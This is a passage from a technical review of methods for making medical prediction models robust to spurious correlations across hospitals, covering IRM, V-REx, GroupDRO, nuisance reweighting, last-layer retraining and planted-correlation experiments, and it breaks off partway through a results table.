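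The invariant predictor, X₁, has more than ten times the squared error of the pooled predictor, so it scores better only when λ is large. Before the penalty, its total loss is about 28 higher, and the pooled predictor's penalty is 0.69λ, so λ must be above 41. Even then, a compromise between the two predictors scores better than either. With λ = 10,000, the best predictor still gives the laboratory value a coefficient of about 0.12. This coefficient shrinks roughly in proportion to the cube root of λ, so halving it takes a λ about eight times as large.

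### Coloured digits and the choice of settings

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, the handwritten-digit experiment that the numbers for the three hospitals come from. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They coloured each image to match its label after the flips, then reversed the colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

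IRMv1 reached 70.8% accuracy in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment. In the test environment, ordinary training reached only 17.1% and a network given greyscale images reached 73.0%, so IRMv1 removed most of the dependence on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching representations within each class could in principle have worked equally well, because the frequencies of digits and labels were the same in every environment.

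But this result depended on accuracy in the test environment, which a developer would not know. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1, such as the value of λ, and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. They chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that most earlier work on this dataset also used the test environment to choose settings.

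Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. They tested each method on each of the three environments in turn, training on the other two with 20 random settings. They then compared three ways of choosing among the resulting networks.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
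| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Held-out images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

These figures are averages over the three test environments, so they are not comparable with the 66.9% above. IRM had a clear advantage only when the researchers chose its settings with labelled data from the test environment.

When the test environment is the one with reversed colours, the held-out images come only from the training environments, where networks that use the shortcut are more accurate, as in the three-hospital example. Choosing the most accurate network therefore discards the ones for which IRM has worked. With only two training environments, leaving out one at a time means that each trial network learns from a single environment, so IRM has no second environment to compare.

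Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method for domain generalization is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. Across their seven image datasets, none of the eight alternatives to ordinary training beat ordinary training's average accuracy by more than one percentage point, however they chose the settings. Colored MNIST was the only dataset in which the relation between image and label changed with the environment, so the other six were a weaker test of what IRM is designed to do.

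### Risk extrapolation

A simpler approach is to compare the losses themselves. At hospitals A and B, following the mark gives error rates of 20% and 10%, while following the opacity gives 25% at both. A difference in error rate between training hospitals is a warning that the error could be much greater elsewhere, as it is at hospital C. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) therefore penalizes the variance of the losses. Its main method, V-REx, minimizes

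Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + β Var(R¹(f), …, Rᵐ(f))

where m is the number of training environments and β sets the weight of the penalty. Minimizing the loss at the worst training hospital would not have the same effect, because the mark's worst error rate, 20%, is still better than the opacity's 25%.

V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy on the test environment of Colored MNIST, using settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen based on that same environment. It scored 52.1%, about the same as ordinary training, in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test, where settings were chosen on the training environments. V-REx did better than IRM on versions of the coloured digits where the mix of digits or shades also differed between environments. When these differences were strong, none of the 340 settings tried for IRM gave better than chance accuracy. V-REx beat chance in 2% to 24% of trials, depending on the version.

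Equal losses are the wrong target when outcomes are harder to predict at one hospital than at another. In the regression example, the invariant predictor, which uses the exposure, has errors of 10 and 20, whereas the pooled predictor has errors of 0.92 and 0.96. The pooled predictor's losses are lower and vary less, so V-REx would not choose the invariant predictor at any value of β. The V-REx paper acknowledges this weakness and reports poor results when noise in the outcome varies across environments. Hospitals plausibly differ in this way, since the Epic sepsis model performed worse at those with sicker patients.

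### The number of environments

Colored MNIST has two training environments and one spurious feature. Images from real hospitals may have many spurious features, such as contrast, sharpness, lettering and the patient's position. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM needs data from more hospitals when there are more spurious features.

In their model, the outcome y is 1 or −1 with equal probability in every environment. The invariant features are normally distributed with mean yμ_c, and the environmental features with mean yμₑ, where μₑ differs between environments. The network receives an invertible mixture of these features and has unlimited data. Suppose the mixture is linear and there are dₑ environmental features. If the number of training environments E is greater than dₑ, then, apart from degenerate cases, every non-trivial linear solution that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores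 the environmental features. If E ≤ dₑ and the means μₑ are linearly independent, some solution satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor. IRM then selects a predictor that depends on spurious features, even if it solves its optimization problem exactly.

An example with two spurious marks, each with variance 1, shows why. The table gives their average values in ill patients, and the averages in healthy patients have the opposite sign.

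| Hospital | First mark | Second mark | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| New hospital | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each mark alone has a different relation to the diagnosis at A and B, but their sum has the same relation at both. A representation that contains the sum therefore satisfies IRM's constraint exactly. A classifier that uses only the sum is wrong for 1.7% of patients at A and B, compared with 25% for a classifier that uses the opacity. At the new hospital, the classifier that uses the sum is wrong for 92% of patients.

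Training on a third hospital where both marks average 1 would expose the problem, because the sum would average 2 there. No other weighted combination of the marks would have the same relation at all three hospitals. In general, each hospital adds one equation that the weights must satisfy, and each environmental feature adds one weight, so the equations usually have a solution if there are at least as many features as hospitals. The argument requires that the spurious features vary independently enough between hospitals and that the network can combine them in any proportion.

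For a different linear model, Arjovsky and colleagues had proved that a representation of rank r built from d inputs stays invariant in new environments if there are more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied training environments. With 10 inputs and a rank of 5, this means more than 7 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues object that the requirement becomes extreme for images, where d is the number of pixels, and that the theorem does not determine which rank training will produce.

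Nobody knows how many independent traces a hospital leaves in a chest X-ray. Most of the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies described earlier trained on two or three sources, so even a few such traces would be too many for these methods to ignore. The Cancer Genome Atlas has slides from more than 140 institutions, which should allow the methods to handle more traces.

### Far from the training data

For non-linear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that even many environments may not be enough. They construct a representation that contains only the invariant features near the training data and all the features everywhere else, where the last layer uses them as ordinary training would.

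This predictor has almost no IRM penalty because hardly any training patients fall in the outer region. In one version of the construction, their share is at most exp(−dₑ/8), or about four in a million with 100 environmental features. At a hospital far enough from all the training hospitals, almost every patient falls in the outer region, where the predictor is equivalent to one produced by ordinary training. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed there, it misclassifies nearly every patient. The same argument applies to V-REx and several similar methods.

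The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that IRM's objective could not reliably distinguish it from the intended one, but not that training a network would find it. The theorem also requires the new hospital to be very different from the training hospitals. With two training hospitals and 100 features, it guarantees that the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training for 98% of patients if the new hospital differs by about 3.4 standard deviations on a typical feature. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can memorize them.

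But hospital images may satisfy that last condition, since Zech and colleagues' network identified an X-ray's hospital almost perfectly. A network that can recognize hospitals A and B from a detail other than the mark could give each patient the probability of illness that is correct for that combination of cues at that hospital. These predictions satisfy IRM's constraint even though they use the mark. The constraint compares hospitals only for patients with the same representation, so it has little effect if patients from different hospitals rarely share one. Kamath and colleagues cite Ahuja, Wang and others, who argue that IRM can have an advantage over ordinary training only when the environments overlap significantly.

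### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which arises with only one spurious feature and unlimited data. They simplified Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no cues. In the three-hospital example, these cues are the opacity, now wrong for 10% of patients everywhere, and the mark, wrong for 20% at one training hospital and 25% at the other. Predictions run from −1 for certainly healthy to 1 for certainly ill, and the loss is half the squared error. The IRMv1 column shows the solution with a very large λ.

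| | Ordinary training | Full IRM | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with opacity and mark | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Prediction with opacity and no mark | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss at the training hospitals | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.15 and 0.17 |
| Loss where the mark is wrong for 90% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Full IRM ignores the mark, as intended. IRMv1 relies on it even more than ordinary training does and has the highest loss at the new hospital.

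The cause is that IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by one number would improve them. Write p for the prediction when a patient has both cues and q when the patient has only the opacity, with opposite signs for the opposite findings. If the mark is wrong with probability β, the penalty is zero when

p²(0.9 − 0.8β) + q²(0.1 + 0.8β) = p(0.9 − β) + q(β − 0.1)

Because β appears only to the first power, any p and q that satisfy this equation at two hospitals satisfy it at every hospital. One solution is p = q = 0.8, which ignores the mark. Another is p = 0.96 and q = 0.29, which has a lower loss at the training hospitals, so IRMv1 selects it. Adding hospitals does not eliminate either solution, and IRMv1's choice changes only if the mark becomes much less reliable on average in the training data.

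Full IRM excludes the second solution because its last layer can treat each predicted value separately. The average outcome of patients who receive a prediction of 0.29 varies between hospitals, so no single last layer is best at all of them. The failure therefore depends on restricting the last layer to a single multiplication and on the opacity being a good cue. Solving the equation for other error rates shows that the unwanted solutions exist only if the opacity is wrong for fewer than about 15% of patients. The corresponding rate in the original Colored MNIST was 25%, which helps explain why IRMv1 could succeed there.

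The example is less damaging than it may look, because all three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, so the failure affects the probabilities but not the accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these error rates, IRMv1 and ordinary training did about equally badly in the new environment, although the theory predicted that IRMv1 would do worse.

Limited data cause another difficulty, because in real samples even the intended predictor relates to the outcome slightly differently at each hospital. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by shifting the error rates of three training environments by up to half a percentage point. After the shift, the only predictor with zero penalty in all three was the one that always predicts zero. This makes the lack of a sound way to choose λ more serious, since a λ that is too small leaves the spurious feature in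 place and one that is too large removes everything.

Full IRM can also select the wrong predictor when several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which either of two features gives an invariant predictor, but one predictor's loss varies between environments. If that predictor has the lower loss in the training environments, IRM selects it, even though the other has the lower worst-case loss.

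### Conditions under which fewer environments suffice

Peters and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough for invariant causal prediction in a linear model with normally distributed noise, for example if the second environment changes the amount of noise in every input variable. In some causal structures, changing a single cause of the outcome is enough.

Kamath and colleagues prove a similar result for full IRM. If the input can take only finitely many values and the probabilities vary analytically (a strong form of smoothness) from one environment to another, almost any two environments are enough to identify every predictor that is invariant across the whole family.

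These results are consistent with those of Rosenfeld and colleagues. With finitely many possible inputs, there are finitely many ways to group patients, and a spurious grouping would look stable at two hospitals only by coincidence. With continuous features, a network can adjust the weights of several marks until their combination looks stable, as in the example of the sum. Patient records with a few coded variables are closer to the finite case, and images are closer to the continuous one. Kamath and colleagues' general proofs for continuous inputs, and for the restricted last layer of IRMv1, require a continuous range of training environments, which no set of hospitals can provide.

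Another reply is to limit how much information the representation contains, which researchers call an information bottleneck. Kartik Ahuja, Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed adding this limit to IRM in 2021, for tasks where the invariant features completely determine the label. If the opacity always indicated the correct diagnosis, a representation containing both the opacity and the mark would satisfy IRM's constraint, because the mark would add no information about the diagnosis at any hospital. The last layer could still give the mark some weight without making an error in training, and then fail at a hospital where marks were much stronger. The limit favours the representation without the mark. It would not reliably exclude the sum of the two marks in the earlier example, because that sum predicts the diagnosis better than the opacity does at both training hospitals.

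## Theory of methods that use a recorded nuisance variable

IRM and the matching methods find spurious features by comparing hospitals, so they need data from several. A developer who already suspects a feature does not need this comparison if the records contain that feature. Many records list the scanner's make, the patient's sex or the clinician who wrote a note. Researchers call such an attribute a nuisance variable when predictions should not depend on it. Most methods that use a nuisance variable need its values only during training.

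Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* why IRM fails when each value of the nuisance variable is treated as an environment. Splitting coloured digits by colour, for example, gives one environment of red images and one of green. These environments cannot overlap, so IRM's constraint has little effect.

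### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a precise definition of the goal. Let Z be the nuisance variable, and let X(z) be the input that the same patient would have produced if Z had been z and nothing else had changed. They call f counterfactually invariant when every version of the input would get the same prediction:

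f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), for all values z and z′

A counterfactually invariant predictor would give an X-ray of the same lungs the same prediction with or without the scanner mark. In the skin-ink experiment, the researchers could check this directly because they photographed each lesion before and after marking it. Usually only one version of an image exists, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that every counterfactually invariant predictor must meet and that a developer can test on ordinary data. The right condition depends on the direction of causation, and on whether the nuisance and the outcome share a cause or are associated only because of how researchers selected the patients.

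| Direction of causation | Source of the association between Z and Y | Predictions must be independent of Z |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome causes input | Common cause or selection | Among patients with the same outcome |
| Input causes outcome | Common cause | Among all patients |
| Input causes outcome | Selection | Among patients with the same outcome |

The last row also assumes that the parts of the input affected by Z add no information about the outcome once Z and the rest of the input are known.

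Pneumonia causes the opacity, so the first row applies to the three-hospital example. At A and B, 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones have an opacity, whether or not they have a mark, so a model that follows the opacity meets that row's condition. It does not meet the second row's condition. Most patients with a mark are ill, so 67.5% of all patients with a mark have an opacity, compared with 32.5% of those without. Penalizing any difference in scores between these two groups would therefore penalize the intended model. Training could make the groups' average scores equal by subtracting 0.35 from the score of every patient with a mark, but then the predictions would depend on the mark.

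The opposite mistake can occur when the input causes the outcome. Suppose a model predicts from a photograph whether a dermatologist will grade a lesion as suspicious. Two clinics see the same kinds of lesion, but the stricter one, which grades milder lesions as suspicious, inks most of its lesions, while the other inks few. Across all patients, a lesion's appearance is unrelated to whether it is inked. But among lesions graded as suspicious, the inked ones are milder on average because more of them come from the stricter clinic. Matching within each grade would therefore penalize a model that uses only the lesion's appearance.

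Veitch and colleagues enforce the chosen condition by adding an MMD penalty to the training loss. The version for the first row is

MMD(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 0; f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 0) + MMD(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 1; f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 1)

This is matching within each outcome class again, with the nuisance variable in place of the hospital.

The experiments with these penalties used Amazon product reviews, not clinical data. In one anticausal task, the spelling of "the" and "a" was altered so that it was associated with the review's score, and then switched. The switch changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels with the within-class penalty, and at best 2.8% with the penalty across all reviews. In a second anticausal task, the penalty across all reviews made the model more sensitive to irrelevant wording than it was with no penalty, as the example of subtracting 0.35 would suggest.

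Meeting the condition does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. The condition concerns groups, so it can hold even if a mark would change individual predictions, provided the changes cancel out. In the anticausal case, if a new hospital differs from the training hospital only in the association between Z and Y, and the disease is equally common at both, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training loss provably also has the lowest loss of all such predictors at the new hospital.

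### Reweighting with a penalty

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, first remove the association between the nuisance and the outcome from the training data. They give each patient with outcome y and nuisance value z the weight

u(y, z) = P(y) P(z) / P(y, z)

In the pooled data from A and B, 42.5% of patients are ill and have a mark, and 7.5% are ill without one. Their weights are 0.25/0.425 = 0.59 and 0.25/0.075 = 3.33. After weighting, half the patients with a mark are ill, so the mark alone predicts nothing, while the opacity is still right 75% of the time. Training then minimizes

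Σᵢ uᵢ ℓ(w(Φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α MMD²(Φ(X) | Z = 0; Φ(X) | Z = 1)

with the same weights in the MMD. Here a penalty across all patients is appropriate, because in the weighted data the patients with and without a mark are equally likely to be ill.

Under Makar and colleagues' assumptions, the weights alone would be enough with unlimited data. In a finite sample, a few patients with large weights make the result unstable, and the penalty reduces this instability. The method requires the nuisance value for every training patient, and every combination of nuisance and outcome must occur. In the early COVID-19 datasets, where all positives came from one source, some weights would be infinite.

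A recorded nuisance variable also helps in choosing settings, which was a serious problem for IRM. Makar and colleagues discard every setting for which the weighted MMD on held-out training data differs significantly from zero. They then choose the best-performing setting from the rest, without using any data from the new environment.

For a clinical test, they used chest X-rays from the public CheXpert dataset, with sex as the nuisance variable. They removed women without pneumonia from the training data until 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. In the shifted test data, pneumonia was equally common in both sexes. The table gives average AUROCs over five repetitions.

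| Method | Test data like the training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty across all patients, no weights in training | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty within each outcome class, no weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Standard training should do well on data like its training data, so its score of 0.71 there suggests a weak baseline. The comparison with weights alone, 0.75 against 0.69, is better evidence for the penalty. The within-class penalty also suits an anticausal task in theory, but it did worse. Makar and colleagues suspect this is because dividing small batches of images by outcome makes the MMD hard to estimate.

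### Features that mix the outcome and the nuisance

Reweighting does not solve the problem if a single measurement reflects both the disease and the nuisance. Suppose y is the severity of a disease, z is an error in a laboratory's calibration, and two blood values are

x₁ = y − z + noise
x₂ = y + z + noise

x₂ helps predict y even when z has no relation to y, so a model fitted to randomized data will use x₂. That model can fail at a hospital where z is low in the sickest patients. The sum x₁ + x₂ is safer because z cancels out.

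Puli and colleagues' method, nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD), looks for representations like this sum. Its first step uses the same weights as Makar and colleagues', in the form P(y)/P(y | z), and estimates P(y | z) with a model. The nuisance can therefore be a whole image region instead of a label with two values. An alternative first step uses a generative model to create new inputs in which y and z are unrelated. The second step maximizes

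E[log p(Y | Φ(X))] − λ I([Y, Φ(X)]; Z)

over the randomized data. I is the mutual information, which is zero only if the outcome and the representation together are independent of the nuisance. If a representation satisfies this condition exactly, Puli and colleagues prove that its predictions are at least as good on average as simply stating the prevalence, whatever the association between nuisance and outcome at the new hospital. They measure this by log-likelihood and again assume that the prevalence itself stays the same.

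In a simulation with a yes-or-no outcome and two mixed measurements, a model trained the standard way was 84% accurate on data like its training data but only 39% accurate after the association reversed. NuRD reached 58%, close to the 62% of the best linear predictor of this kind.

Another test of NuRD combined X-rays from two public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert, and the test data reversed these proportions. The nuisance variable was the border of each image, which lies outside the lungs, so NuRD did not need a label for the hospital. Standard training reached 37% accuracy on the test data, below the 50% expected from guessing. NuRD reached 61% with weights but only 41% with generated images.

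The gain of 24 points over standard training is large, but 61% is still far too low for useful diagnosis. The images were only 32 × 32 pixels, and the test set had 400 images. The method also cannot correct for hospital traces that do not appear in the border.

### Minimizing error in the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) divides the training patients into groups, one for each combination of nuisance and outcome, and minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

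minimize over f: max over groups g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | g]

At hospitals A and B, the rule that follows the mark is wrong for every ill patient without a mark. The opacity rule is wrong for 25% of patients in every group, so GroupDRO selects it. With hospitals as the groups, GroupDRO would still select the mark rule, so the method relies on the developer choosing the right groups. It also needs the nuisance value for every training patient.

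In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found that minimizing the worst group's loss makes little difference if a network can memorize its training data, because the loss is then almost zero in every group. They tested this objective on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the background usually matches the type of bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land.

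With ordinary settings, worst-group accuracy was 60.0% for standard training and 76.9% for GroupDRO. A much stronger penalty on large network weights prevented memorization, and GroupDRO then reached 84.6%, while standard training fell to 21.3%. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognize hair colour and the nuisance variable was sex, both methods scored 41.1% with ordinary settings, and GroupDRO rose to 86.7% with the stronger penalty. None of these experiments used clinical data.

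### Retraining only the last layer

A network's representation may already contain the right feature even if its last layer gives most weight to the wrong one. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on Waterbirds and tested them on the same birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was about 94%, almost as high as for a network trained without misleading backgrounds.

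Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. From separate data, take an equal number of examples from each combination of nuisance and outcome.
3. Keep Φ fixed and fit a new last layer w to the balanced examples by minimizing their average loss plus λ‖w‖₁.

The last term is the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of the new layer's weights toward zero. Only the small balanced set needs nuisance labels. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 74.9% for standard training and 91.4% for GroupDRO. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background no longer helped on typical images.

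The method depends on the network having learned the right feature. Kirichenko and colleagues returned to the images that combined digits with vehicles. When the digit indicated the class in 95% or 99% of the training images, they could recover the vehicle from the representation almost as well as if the network had trained on vehicles alone. They could not recover it as well when the digit indicated the class in every training image.

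Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, but none of the malignant ones did. They pasted patches into some of the malignant images to create the missing group of malignant lesions with patches.

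| Group | Standard training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The new layer missed far fewer cancers but wrongly flagged more benign lesions. Removing a shortcut may not be the main reason for this. Pasting a patch into malignant images hardly changed the original network's accuracy, so the patch did not cause it to miss cancers. The training set had about seven times as many benign as malignant images, and refitting on balanced classes would lower the threshold for calling a lesion malignant even if no shortcut were removed. Le and colleagues also found that some of the features the new layer used responded to both lesions and patches. A new last layer cannot separate the two within a single feature.

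### Notes as another caregiver would have written them

A more direct way to obtain counterfactual invariance is to create the missing versions of each input. Feder, Wald and colleagues, in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, did this for clinical notes. Hospitals often send patients with a particular condition to particular caregivers, so a model can learn to recognize the caregiver's writing style instead of the condition. Given a version x̂ᵢ(c) of patient i's note for each of K caregivers, training minimizes

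(1/NK) Σᵢ Σ_c ℓ(f(x̂ᵢ(c)), yᵢ)

where N is the number of patients. The diagnosis stays the same while the style varies, so the style stops being informative.

Asking a language model to imitate a caregiver is risky. Suppose a caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. An imitation based only on that caregiver's notes might invent a blood pressure reading for someone else's patient. Feder and colleagues therefore use the rest of the record. To estimate what caregiver c would have written in patient i's discharge summary, they find a patient j with the same diagnosis, similar medications and laboratory results, and the same earlier caregiver, whose summary c did write. They then compute

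x̂ᵢ(c) = xᵢ,pre + (xⱼ − xⱼ,pre)

Each x is a list of numbers that a language model produces from a note, and "pre" marks a note from earlier in the stay. The formula assumes that the change between the two notes would have been the same for both patients if c had written both summaries. The result is a new representation, not a readable note. In another version of the method, a language model rewrites the text.

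The researchers trained models to identify clinical conditions in notes from MIMIC-III and tested them on notes from another source, i2b2-2010. Precision (the share of the model's findings that were correct) was more than 7 percentage points higher than with standard training, and recall (the share of true conditions it found) was more than 8 points higher. The method also outperformed reweighting, an MMD penalty, IRM and GroupDRO, all of which improved on standard training. Simply asking a language model for more training examples helped less than any of these. The two sets of notes probably differ in more than writing style, so the gain does not measure how much the original model relied on the caregiver.

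*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea at prediction time. A language model rewrites only the parts of a text that express a known shortcut, such as the names and pronouns that reveal gender in a biography.

### Missing nuisance values

Hospitals often record a nuisance variable for only some patients. In *Learning Invariant Representations with Missing Data*, Goldstein, Puli and colleagues (2022) prove that applying the penalty to those patients alone can reject an invariant model or accept one that is not invariant.

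In the three-hospital example, 75% of ill patients have an opacity, with or without a mark. Suppose that 80% of the ill patients with a mark come from a ward where staff record the scanner type only if the X-ray shows an opacity, while staff elsewhere always record it. Of every 100 ill patients with a mark, the scanner is known for 60 from that ward, all with an opacity, and 20 from elsewhere, 15 of them with an opacity. Among ill patients with a known scanner, 94% of those with a mark therefore have an opacity, compared with 75% of those without. The penalty would wrongly treat the opacity as a trace of the scanner.

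Goldstein and colleagues estimate the MMD for all patients in three ways. The first gives more weight to patients whose kind of record often lacks the nuisance value, using an estimate of G(X, Y), the probability that the value is present. The second uses m(X, Y), the expected nuisance value for each patient, instead of the recorded value. The third combines them. With Δ = 1 when the value is present and 0 otherwise, the combination follows the same principle as this formula for the average of Z:

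E[Z] = E[ΔZ/G − (Δ − G)m/G]

The formula is correct if either G or m is correct. All three methods assume that, given the input and the outcome, whether the value is missing does not depend on the value itself. The assumption would fail if patients from one ethnic group more often declined to state their ethnicity for reasons not in the record.

A clinical test used MIMIC data to predict whether an intensive-care stay would last more than two and a half days. The nuisance was whether the record described the patient as white, and the researchers hid it for about 80% of patients not recorded as male. In test data where the association between the nuisance and length of stay was reversed, accuracy was 0.64 both for standard training and for a penalty that used only the observed nuisance values. The second estimator reached 0.66, matching a penalty with complete data, but the combined estimator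 reached only 0.62, apparently because its estimates were too variable. The differences are small and come from three runs per method.

### Covariates that affect the outcome

All of these methods assume that the nuisance should not influence the prediction. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness in Health* (Blaas, Miller and colleagues, 2023) objects that many attributes in medical records, such as age, affect the risk of disease. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) develops the argument in full.

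Suppose that a heart condition affects 5% of patients under 70 and 20% of those 70 or older. Suppose also that, at any age, a finding on an electrocardiogram (ECG) is three times as likely in patients with the condition as in those without it. At one hospital 20% of patients are 70 or older, and at another 60% are.

| Probability of the condition, given the finding | First hospital | Second hospital |
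|---|---|---|
| Age unknown | 21% | 33% |
| Under 70 | 14% | 14% |
| 70 or over | 43% | 43% |

A model that ignores age gives the wrong probability at the second hospital, while a model that includes age remains correct. Making the predictions independent of age cannot fix this and may remove signs of age from the ECG that would have helped.

The general argument is short. Let V be the covariate. If V affects both the disease Y and the measurement X, and Y also affects X, then by Bayes' rule

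P(Y | X, V) = P(X | Y, V) P(Y | V) / Σ_y P(X | y, V) P(y | V)

No term on the right depends on P(V), so the prediction stays correct when the mix of patients changes. P(Y | X) averages over V, so it usually changes with that mix.

Blaas and colleagues simulated a case in which ignoring V is especially harmful. In the printed parameters, 80% of patients with V = 0 and 90% of those with V = 1 are ill. X is normally distributed with variance 1. When V = 0, its mean is −1 in healthy patients and 1 in ill ones. When V = 1, its mean is 3 in healthy patients and −3 in ill ones, so a high X indicates illness when V = 0 but health when V = 1. They fitted the models to a population in which 40% of patients had V = 1, then varied this share. The parameters imply the following accuracies.

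| Share with V = 1 | X only, fitted at 40% | X only, refitted to the new mix | X and V, fitted at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 85% | 90% |
| 40% | 85% | 85% | 93% |
| 90% | 91% | 95% | 99% |

Accuracy rises down the table partly because the disease is easier to detect when V = 1. The accuracy lost to the shift is the difference between the two X-only columns. The model with both inputs loses none, since refitting would not change it. Blaas and colleagues report a worse failure, with the X-only model doing worse than a random predictor once V = 1 for more than 80% of patients, but the printed parameters do not reproduce this. Makar and colleagues' method was not robust either, even though Blaas and colleagues chose its settings using accuracy across the shifted populations.

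Including V can also make almost no difference. In a second simulation, where X alone was almost as informative as X and V together, all the models performed close to the optimum. Blaas and colleagues found a similar result with real ECGs. They trained a network on PTB-XL, a public dataset of 21,837 recordings, to detect four kinds of abnormality, and raised the share of test patients over 74 from 25% to 90%. Including age improved performance slightly for heart attacks and conduction problems but not consistently for the other two. Age may have added little because the ECG already contains much of the same information. A model could explain 64% of the variation in age from the ECG alone.

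Including V can do harm if V's association with the disease is spurious. In a third simulation, P(V | Y) changed while the prevalence of the disease stayed the same. Neither the model with V nor the one without it was robust, and Makar and colleagues' method did slightly better than the model using only X.

If a developer has some diagnoses from the new hospital, comparing disease rates between the hospitals can help distinguish the cases. Including age is reasonable if the rate of disease at each age is the same at both hospitals. The scanner mark fails this check at hospitals A and B. Without such data, the choice depends on medical knowledge, and researchers may classify the same variable differently. Goldstein and colleagues give body mass index as an example of a nuisance when predicting diabetes, because diabetes often occurs at lower values in India and Taiwan than in the United States.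 Blaas and colleagues give it as an example of a cause that a heart model should include, because obesity can enlarge the heart's left ventricle.

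## Controlled experiments with planted correlations in medical data

When a model does worse at a new hospital, many things have usually changed at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop a spurious feature caused. Researchers can isolate the feature's effect by planting the correlation themselves. They take real patient data, pick a feature that should not affect the prediction, and correlate it with the outcome in the training data as strongly as they like. Then they test the model on data in which the correlation is absent or reversed. If nothing else has changed, a difference in the score beyond chance comes from the model's use of that feature. Zech and colleagues did this by varying the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital, and Makar and colleagues did it by removing women without pneumonia from their training data.

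A researcher can plant a correlation by adding a feature to the records, altering a measurement or an image, or leaving out patients until a feature and the outcome are correlated. Leaving out patients keeps the remaining records unaltered, but it shrinks the training set and changes the mix of patients.

### Eight methods before any planting

The 2021 study *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* compared eight training methods on intensive-care records and chest X-rays, first unmodified and then with planted correlations. The methods were ERM, IRM, V-REx, CORAL, GroupDRO (with environments as the groups), RVP, IGA and MLDG. RVP penalizes the standard deviation of the environments' losses, whereas V-REx penalizes their variance. IGA aligns the gradients of the loss across environments. MLDG simulates a shift during training by holding out some of the training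 environments.

The intensive-care records came from eICU, a database of about 200 American hospitals. The task was to predict from the first 48 hours of data whether a patient would die in hospital. Of the 30,680 patients, 11.5% did. The researchers trained on hospitals in the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested on the South, where the patients' demographics differed most. For the X-rays, they trained on collections from Boston and Stanford and tested on one from Alicante in Spain. One X-ray task was to detect eight findings, and another was to detect pneumonia alone.

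The researchers tried ten random settings for each method and chose among the resulting models in two ways, using either held-out patients from the training environments or a separate validation environment. For the X-rays, the validation environment was the NIH collection, and for the intensive-care records it was a group of hospitals with no recorded region. They repeated the procedure five times. The table gives average AUROCs on the unmodified data, with settings chosen using the held-out patients from the training environments.

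| Task | ERM | Best other method | Model trained only at the test site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.879 | 0.876 (MLDG) | 0.852 |
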